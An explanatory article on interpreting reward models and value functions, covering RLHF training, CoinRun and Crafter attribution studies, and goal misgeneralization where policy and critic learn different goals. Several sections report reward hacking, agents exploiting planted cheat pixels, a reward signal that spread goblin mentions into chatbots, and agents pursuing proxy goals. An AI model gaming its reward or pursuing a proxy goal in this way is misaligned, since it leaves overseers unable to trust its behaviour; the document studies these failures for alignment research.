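# Interpreting reward models and value functions directly

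## Reward models, value functions and the policies they train

In reinforcement learning, a neural network acts, something grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The network that acts is called the policy, or actor, and it might pick moves in a video game or write text in a chatbot. The grader is very often a neural network too. A reward model scores how good an outcome is, and is usually trained on human comparisons. A value function predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. Here, "critic" refers to both, although papers on actor-critic training use it only for the value function.

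In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe interpretability research as the effort to learn what models have learned and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their output. They consider this necessary because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This applies to reward models and value functions as much as to policies. Developers choose the comparisons and the training rule, but they don't specify what the resulting network will reward. One way to find out is to inspect the network directly. It is harder to determine how much the findings reveal about a policy trained on the network's scores.

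### States, rewards and values

A state $s$ is the situation the policy faces, an action $a$ is what it does there, and a reward $r_t$ is the number it receives at step $t$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the language-model case, writes the discounted return, the quantity that training tries to raise, as

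$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Three further definitions build on it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value function $V$ is the average return from a state. The action value $Q$ is the average return after taking a particular action in that state. The advantage $A$ measures how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour. All three quantities depend on the policy, which the superscript $\pi$ denotes.

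In a toy game, the agent starts in a room with a key on the floor. It can leave for a reward of 2, which ends the game, or take the key, which gives no reward. Once it has the key, it can open a chest for a reward of 10, which also ends the game. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policy takes the key with probability 0.5, otherwise leaves, and always opens the chest once it has the key. Holding the key is then worth $V = 10$. Taking it is worth $Q = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, leaving is worth $Q = 2$, and the starting room is worth $V = 0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.5$. Taking the key has an advantage of 3.5 and leaving has an advantage of −3.5, so training shifts the policy towards taking the key.

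If the policy instead opens the chest only one time in ten and otherwise leaves with nothing, holding the key is worth 1, taking it is worth 0.9, and the starting room is worth 1.45. The advantage of taking the key falls to −0.55. The rewards haven't changed, but taking the key is now worse than the policy's average action in that room, and an accurate value function has to reflect that.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, when the whole answer gets a single score. Lambert notes that practitioners set $\gamma$ to 1 because they grade the finished answer rather than its separate tokens.

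### Building a reward model

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model. Its developers remove the output layer, which turned the network's last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and install a single linear unit instead. (A hidden state is the long list of numbers by which the network represents the text at one position.) If $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the score is

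$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

with the same weight vector $w$ and constant $b$ for every text.

People find it hard to put a number on an answer and much easier to pick the better of two, so the training data are pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

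Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from the theory of choice. Suppose a judge perceives each answer's score plus a random error, and picks the answer with the higher perceived score. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of each pick is exactly the expression above. Training minimises the loss $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ over all pairs.

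One of their sample prompts asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests saying you were busy. Suppose an untrained reward model scores the preferred answer 0.4 and the other 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the predicted probability of the human's choice is $\sigma(-0.6) = 0.35$ and the loss is 1.04. Training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, each with a gradient magnitude of $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. After more training, the scores might be 1.6 and 0.1. The probability is then 0.82, the loss 0.20, and the gradient magnitude only 0.18, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little further influence.

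Adding 100 to both scores would not change any of these figures, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. Zeng and colleagues point out that more than one reward function generally fits a given set of preferences, which makes any two reward models harder to compare.

### How the parts fit together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, train a reward model on comparisons between answers, and then train the policy on the reward model's scores for the policy's own answers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of actor-critic training, popularised the last stage. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count four networks in PPO.

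| Network | Weights in this stage | What it computes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Change | The answers, token by token | Goes to users |
| Reward model | Fixed | One score per finished answer | Discarded |
| Value function | Change | Expected return at every token | Discarded |
| Reference model (the policy as it stood before this stage) | Fixed | Its own probabilities for the same tokens | Discarded |

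A round begins with the policy answering a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer. Wherever the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, a penalty comes off the reward, to stop the policy from wandering into text that scores well and reads badly. The value function estimates the return at each token, and the difference between the actual return and the estimate serves as the advantage. Two updates follow. The policy's update raises

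$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

so that, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20 per cent more likely than when the policy wrote it. The value function's update shrinks the squared gap between its estimates and the returns. Besta and colleagues explain why one grader stays fixed and the other cannot: the reward model supplies a stationary target, while expected returns shift every time the policy does. A detail for anyone reading a value function is that it usually learns returns with the drift penalty already taken off, so its output is not a pure forecast of the reward model's score.

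Training a value function about the size of the policy takes a lot of memory and compute, and Lambert adds that researchers have no settled recipe for training one from a language model. DeepSeek therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the correct early steps of a proof that goes wrong on its last line.

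GRPO still needs a source of rewards. In mathematics and programming, that source is often an ordinary program that checks the answer or runs tests. A GRPO run that uses such a program has no learned reward model or value function to inspect.

Several papers from 2026 bring the value function back. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, use a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution before rating its chance of success from 0 to 10. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give the value function information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer. *Start Classifying* (2026) keeps a conventional critic but trains it to learn values by classification instead of fitting a single number. *VIMPO* (2026) has no separate value network and derives a value from the policy's own probabilities relative to a frozen reference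 model. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that GRPO already contains value information, because the gradient that passes back through the policy behaves, on average, like a value signal. The derivation treats discrete tokens as if they were continuous, and even if it is right, a signal present during an update does not leave a separate component that researchers could later inspect.

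### What is good, and what predicts reward

An ideal reward model for the toy game scores the key at 0 and the chest at 10. An ideal value function scores holding the key at 10, because the competent policy always goes on to get the chest. Anything that helps produce reward gets a high value even if it isn't rewarded itself, and so does anything that merely tends to come before reward. Someone who examined only the value function and found that keys raised its output could not tell whether the designers reward keys.

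A value estimate is also specific to one policy. Shan and colleagues found that even GPT-5 was inaccurate at estimating another model's chance of solving a problem when it lacked enough information about that model. Judging whether a finished answer is right doesn't require information about the model that wrote it.

Errors in the two kinds of critic do different damage, too. The policy climbs whatever the reward model scores highly, flaws included. A value function in its usual role supplies only a baseline $b(s)$, a number to subtract from the return, and a baseline that depends on the state alone cancels on average:

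$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A bad baseline makes training noisier but doesn't redirect it, because the baseline's effect on the updates cancels out on average. Shan and colleagues conclude that value functions resist reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its scores. The cancellation fully supports that conclusion only when training uses the measured return to the end of the answer. Many PPO set-ups reduce noise by replacing part of that return with the value function's own later estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against relying on this with language models because it biases training.

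Three gaps therefore separate what designers want from what a trained policy does. The first is between the intended objective and the reward. People's choices cover a limited set of answers, so a reward model can learn a proxy, such as length, that was merely correlated with the better answers. The second gap, between reward and value, comes from the means and accompaniments just described and from ordinary prediction error. GRPO doesn't have this gap because it has no value function. The third is between the critic and the policy, because the network that produces the scores is separate from the one that produces the behaviour.

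### The case for reading the critic, and a doubt

A reward model is easier to test than a chatbot because it returns a single number for any text, whereas a chatbot's dispositions show up across long stretches of text and shift with the wording of the prompt. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, emphasized that a researcher can write two passages that differ in one respect and see which scores higher. The essay also complained that developers treated reward models as by-products of training and hardly looked at them. A reward model's internals are also easier to analyze in one respect. The score is a projection of the last hidden state onto the fixed vector $w$, so anything that raises the score must ultimately move that state along $w$, which the analyst knows before starting, whereas a policy's output layer has no built-in direction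 for "good".

The same essay fed a growing sentence to a public reward model, and the score swung widely. "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.201, and two more words raised it to 2.377. Fragments are a slightly unfair test because the model was trained on complete answers, but the swings show that a raw score explains little.

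The reward model also exists before the policy has trained on it, so inspecting it can reveal flaws before the policy learns them. OpenAI found one such flaw only after its chatbots had started mentioning goblins and gremlins, especially under a personality setting named "Nerdy". According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company compared answers from training that contained the creature words with answers that did not, and found one reward signal that scored the creature versions higher. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins too. The comparison needed only answers and their scores, so in principle OpenAI could have run it before training the policy. However, a controlled comparison only tests a suspicion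 that someone already holds, so someone would first have had to suspect that the reward favored goblins.

A policy may not share what its critic encodes, which casts doubt on the whole approach of interpreting critics directly. The policy never receives the critic's internal features, and its weights change only in response to the critic's scores on the answers it happened to write. A reward model could strongly favor or penalize a kind of text that the policy never produces, and that preference would not affect the policy. *Le Critique* gives an extreme case for value functions in its Sudoku experiments, where the value function receives the solved grid while the policy works from the puzzle. A researcher might well find the solution represented in that value function at every move, but would be wrong to infer that the policy had it too. The mismatch can also occur when no information is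 withheld from the policy, since experimenters have trained game agents whose value estimates and moves point to different goals.

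## Tracing a game agent's value estimate to objects on the screen

Researchers first analyzed a value function in detail in video games, where everything that might matter is on the screen and the experimenter knows the rules. In the founding study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues tried to find which objects raised or lowered the value estimate of an agent playing CoinRun.

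CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level. The coin is the only reward, so the value function in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per time step. Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for around 2 billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. The network has no memory and receives a single 64-by-64-pixel image, with the agent's speed drawn in a corner. The value function and policy share five convolutional layers (grids of small pattern detectors) and two fully connected layers. The final layer has one output unit for the value and nine for the policy's preferences among actions.

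### From a frame to a coloured map

The third convolutional layer was the interpretable one because its activations corresponded to objects. It has 32 numbers, called channels, at each position in the image. Let $A(x)$ be these activations for frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The task is to divide $V(x)$ among the activations.

A simple way is to multiply each activation by the gradient of $F$ at that point, but this fails when a response levels off. Suppose a coin channel adds 0.4 to the value as it rises from 0 to 1 and adds nothing beyond that. If the channel stands at 2, the gradient there is zero, and the coin gets no credit. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

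$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 0.4 for half the path and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.2. Multiplying by 2 gives 0.4 for the coin. The entries always add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the value estimate minus the network's output when the whole layer is set to zero.

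Thirty-two channels are too many to look at, so the researchers compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as a product $WH$ of two smaller ones. Each row of the large table is one position in one of a few thousand frames, and each column is a channel. $H$ holds a few patterns, each a mixture of channels, and $W$ records how strongly each pattern appears at each position. Factorizing the activations gave recognisable patterns, but factorizing the attributions worked better because it favours channels whose response changes the value. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers entered the positive and negative parts separately. They then looked at the image patches that activated each pattern most strongly and labelled the patterns by hand, with names such as "coin", "buzzsaw" and "enemy moving left".

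Each pattern gets a colour. One copy of the frame has coloured circles where patterns raised the value estimate ("good news", as Hilton and colleagues call it), and another has circles where patterns lowered it. Larger circles mean larger contributions. The attribution is very concentrated. In one frame, ten pairs of position and channel accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total.

The signs sometimes look wrong. In that same frame, the buzzsaw pattern raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that when objects appear together, the network can split the credit between them arbitrarily. Coins and long walls, for example, both mark the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with the same output. The maps show how one network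 computes value on ordinary levels, where such cues always appear together. Later experimenters separated them by moving the coin.

### Two false detections and a test by deletion

To find errors without watching every frame, Hilton and colleagues searched for unusual values of the generalized advantage estimate, which PPO computes in any case:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

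Each $\delta$ compares the value at one step with the reward and value that follow, and $\lambda$, here 0.95, controls how far ahead the sum reaches. When the estimate is too high for a single frame, $\delta$ at that frame is negative. For example, if the estimate jumps from 95% to 98% and falls back, $\delta$ at the high frame is about −0.03. A surprising event in the game produces the same signal, so someone still has to look at the frames to tell whether the estimate was wrong.

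The jump from 95% to 98% was a real case, which the maps traced to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, beside a wall, that activated the coin feature. In another frame, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also in view but contributed less. Both errors lasted one time step and did not change the agent's actions. A lasting mistake about objects can do harm when it is in the reward model. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a robot policy on a reward model that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 percentage points, while successes rose by 10.2.

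A label such as "buzzsaw" is a hypothesis about a feature, and Hilton and colleagues tested it by deleting the feature. If $v$ is its direction in the space of channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of an activation lies along $v$. They multiplied the next layer's weights by $P$, which cut that feature off from the rest of the network, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

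| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at a left-moving enemy | Failed at a right-moving enemy | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature deleted | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deleting features increased the kinds of failure expected from their labels. Failures involving right-moving enemies also rose, probably because enemies can turn round. These results are much better evidence for the labels than a plausible-looking map. But deleting the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39 per cent as many extra failures as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them that the map left out. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 per cent at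 most before other abilities suffered.

The researchers found these features by attribution to the value output, but they measured the effects of editing them by how the agent died, which depends on the policy. The test works because the value and policy outputs share their layers. If the value function had been a separate network, deleting its buzzsaw feature after training would not have changed the agent's moves.

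### Why varied levels made the features readable

Training on many random levels was essential to finding any readable features. Hilton and colleagues generalized this into the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network should usually form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if its training data varies enough at that level, and only if it does. They argue for the "only if" half on the grounds that a network that sees little variety can memorize what it sees, and doesn't need features that carry over to new cases. They are less certain of the "if" half, which they describe as something that happens very often in practice. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects but has only a handful of visual textures and a few simple rules. Consistent with the hypothesis, the network's features made sense only at the level of objects.

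They tested the idea by limiting the number of training levels and training two models for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each model. The averages below come from their published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%–23% |
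| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%–96% |

Every model finished more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, so the difference between them can't be seen in their training scores. The value estimate of the agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, apparently because the network had memorized how many steps remained, and its features corresponded to irrelevant background objects. Its value estimates could be accurate on those levels without depending on coins or enemies.

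The trend is strong overall but less consistent at the low end. Going from 100 to 1,000 training levels improves performance on new levels but not interpretability. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were subjective, that raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value graph, and that raters introduced selection bias by stopping once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

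Low visual variety also seems to explain why gradient-based feature visualization, another standard technique, failed on CoinRun. The technique starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds strongly. It often produces a recognisable picture for networks that classify photographs, but for CoinRun it produced clouds of colour at every layer past the first. Hilton and colleagues changed the amount of jitter, penalized extreme colours, tried other objectives, and retrained the network with randomly generated artwork, but none of this helped. Their explanation is that a few small configurations of pixels are enough to recognise everything in the game. Such shortcuts work on real frames but respond unpredictably to the strange images that the optimization produces. They therefore labelled features from real frames, although this can mislead too, because an object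 that merely tends to appear near the true cause will also show up in the examples.

### Earlier maps of actor and critic, and the case against them

Three years before, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had drawn separate maps for the two outputs of an actor-critic network. They blurred a small patch of the current frame around pixel $(i,j)$ and measured how far the value moved:

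$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred. The actor's map uses the same formula with the policy's raw action scores in place of $V$. Because the difference is squared, these maps, unlike the CoinRun maps, don't show whether a patch raised or lowered the value.

The regions that most affected the actor were generally very different from those that most affected the critic. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted a particular alien before the shot, and the critic's map highlighted it afterwards, as the reward approached. In Breakout, good players dig a tunnel through the brick wall and bounce the ball behind it. The critic's map was nearly blank at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for another 70 frames.

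To check the maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on frames with an expert's recommended move encoded in a few pixels at the top. The maps showed that the agents were using these pixels to cheat, which was not apparent from their play. Of 31 students, 48 per cent judged the cheating Breakout agent the more robust after watching plain video, and 26 per cent did after seeing the maps. The agents learned by copying an expert's moves, so the check supports the actor's map rather than the critic's.

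Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, criticized how people interpreted saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers and found that only three had been tested further. They then ran their own tests in versions of the games where they could move objects. In Breakout, if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, its map should follow the tunnel when the brick wall is mirrored, but it didn't. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so they altered the score in four ways. Performance fell by differing amounts, while the maps barely changed. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. One problem is that the game would never display a blurred patch, so a network's output on such a frame may mean little.

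More recent measurements give similar results, at least for actions. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues checked whether the regions that a map highlights are enough to reproduce the agent's choice. The blur method scored 92.7 per cent in a highway-driving simulator and 16.9 per cent in Super Mario Bros. They attribute the method's failures to perturbing one patch at a time, which misses features that matter only in combination. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) note another problem with agents that output a separate value for every action. Each output mixes the value of the situation with the value of the move, and a map cannot show which of the two a region affected.

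The CoinRun study only partly addresses this criticism. Its deletions are the kind of test Atrey and colleagues wanted, but its attributions also depend on scaled-down activations that no real frame would produce. Researchers have since used saliency maps on learned reward functions, where the same cautions apply.

### Changing the state instead of the pixels

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) avoid unnatural images by editing the game state. They study a PPO agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health rises or falls. It receives a symbolic list of what is around it and what it carries, so an experimenter can add or remove one item without changing anything else. They predict how the value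 function should rank several versions of a state, then count how often it ranks them that way.

Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. A critic that had only linked diamonds with reward would value a diamond whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. Of the four combinations of diamond and pickaxe being present or absent, the critic gave the highest value to having both in 95.61 per cent of 3,483 states, compared with 25 per cent expected from random ranking. The matching test for iron and a stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.67 per cent of states. These are good results, but they don't fully support the term "world model" in the title, because the value function could respond to the right combination of objects without predicting what happens next. The diamond states also all came from just before a successful collection, so they don't show how the critic values a distant diamond.

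Each achievement gives a reward only once, and the agent has no memory of which ones it has completed, so a full inventory indicates that most of the reward has already been collected. Swapping in a late-game inventory lowered the value estimate in both early and late surroundings in 89.1 per cent of episode pairs. As a result, the critic typically gives a lower value to stone plus a wooden pickaxe than to stone alone, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. Tests that remove a pickaxe are also harder to interpret, because the removal changes what the agent can do and makes the game look less advanced.

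The agent ended 69 per cent of episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, and the value estimates fit this strange behaviour. In 72 per cent of these cases, the predicted value was negative just before the agent walked in. With few achievements left and health about to fall, continuing could well lose the agent more reward than it gained. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, the behaviour disappeared.

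Robot critics can also rely on stand-ins for progress. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, train a critic to predict a robot's chance of success from the simulator's physical state, which the policy never sees. They leave out counts of the policy's own actions, such as failed calls, because the critic uses these counts to track elapsed time and the counts take credit away from grasping. The training data matter too. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), critics fine-tuned only on successful runs lost 26 per cent of their accuracy at telling success from failure.

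### Looking for value inside the policy

Everything so far concerns the critic's output. It is harder to tell whether the policy has a value estimate of its own. Linear probes can help investigate this. A probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some property of the input. If it predicts the property well, the activations contain that information in a simple form, though the network may not use it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

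Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for value estimates in small agents that play Pong against each other and have separate policy and value networks. They trained a probe without value labels. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the probe is trained to find a direction that gives opposite readings for the two players' views of the same moment, with an extra term to keep it from reading zero everywhere. In late layers of the value network, it found something like value. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, which also flip when the players swap places. A probe trained on the value network's outputs did find value information in the policy network. The work is preliminary. Dumas and colleagues computed no accuracy figures, and their value network rated most positions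 as even until the ball had already passed a paddle.

Another method uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2026, researchers applied them to the policies of game and robot agents rather than to critics. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains the features both to rebuild a game agent's activations and to predict its action scores. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) searches 500 robot runs for signs of coming success or failure, which is what a critic would estimate. It uses a dictionary of 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once. A feature that accompanies failure might not cause it, so *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests features by holding them at a high value while the robot's network runs.

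Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared actors and critics in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, and estimated how much information each network's features carried about the training level the agent was in. Relative to a shared network, a separate critic's features carried 35 per cent more, and a separate actor's carried 20 per cent less. This makes sense because value depends on what is left in the particular level, while the right move often doesn't. The finding is also consistent with the CoinRun agent that memorized how long its 100 levels were.

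The separate actor still carried 37 per cent more value information than the shared network, although it was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues asked whether the actor had learned this information through the critic's advantage estimates. If so, it should have extracted a larger share of the value information available in its observations, but that share did not change significantly. Instead, the critic's estimates had steered the policy towards situations where the observations contained more information about value.

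## When the value function and the policy learn different goals

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is next to the wall at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for the coin behaves the same as one that runs to the right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the two by moving the coin. They then compared the policy and the value function of the same agent and found that they had learned different proxies for the coin.

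### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. At test time, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the far end. This happened in training runs with different random seeds.

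An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that switched at random between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

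Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In unfamiliar conditions, the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than the intended objective, and so earns little reward. Falling into lava whenever the coin moved would have been a capability failure instead. The reward function gave reward only for collecting coins throughout, so a misspecified reward did not cause the problem.

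To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$ and gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing one of them. The right-hand sum runs over policies $d$ that follow fixed rules without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths. In a grid world, the calculation gave a path to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path that was random until it met a memorized route. The researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from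 trained agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify how little reward counts as low.

Similar failures appeared in other games. Agents trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another game resembled the earlier toy example with the key and the chest. Only opening chests earned reward, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

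### How much variety prevents the failure

The 100,000 training levels had very different layouts, but the coin was always in the same place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much better at going for it in the test levels, and randomizing a larger share helped further. They took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and others, whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. More variety was needed in the maze, where agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region around the corner.

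Including a few exceptions in training is not guaranteed to prevent goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which a fraction $\alpha$ of levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. For example, if the coin is moved in 2 per cent of levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.02. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can accept one that pursues only the proxy. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible but doesn't establish how likely training is to find it, so it is consistent with the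 CoinRun result.

Their remedy is to choose training levels $\theta$ by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A policy that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is off its path, so an algorithm that selects high-regret levels will keep choosing them. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training led to less misgeneralization than random sampling, though it didn't always prevent it. The method requires such levels to be available in training and to have the correct reward.

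### The critic's peak at the wall

Langosco and colleagues then averaged the value function's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps made from the gradient of the value with respect to the pixels highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. They concede that the coin might still matter somewhat. An average could also hide effects that cancel out across frames.

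These results alone would fit a policy and a critic that had both learned "the end of the level". To separate the two further, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin stood in training, which fits a critic that had learned "be at the wall". A policy that followed these estimates would have made the agent stop there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which fits a policy that had learned "move right".

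Saying that a critic has a goal is a little loose, because a value function only makes predictions. In training, an agent beside the wall could reach the coin, so a high estimate there was correct. The level ended at the coin, so neither the policy nor the critic was trained on what lies beyond the wall, and they extrapolated differently. The critic's lack of response to coins in the middle of a level is partly justified. It is supposed to predict the return of this policy, which runs past coins, so an accurate estimate should rise only when a coin lies in the agent's path. But the high estimate at a wall with no coin is wrong, because no reward follows.

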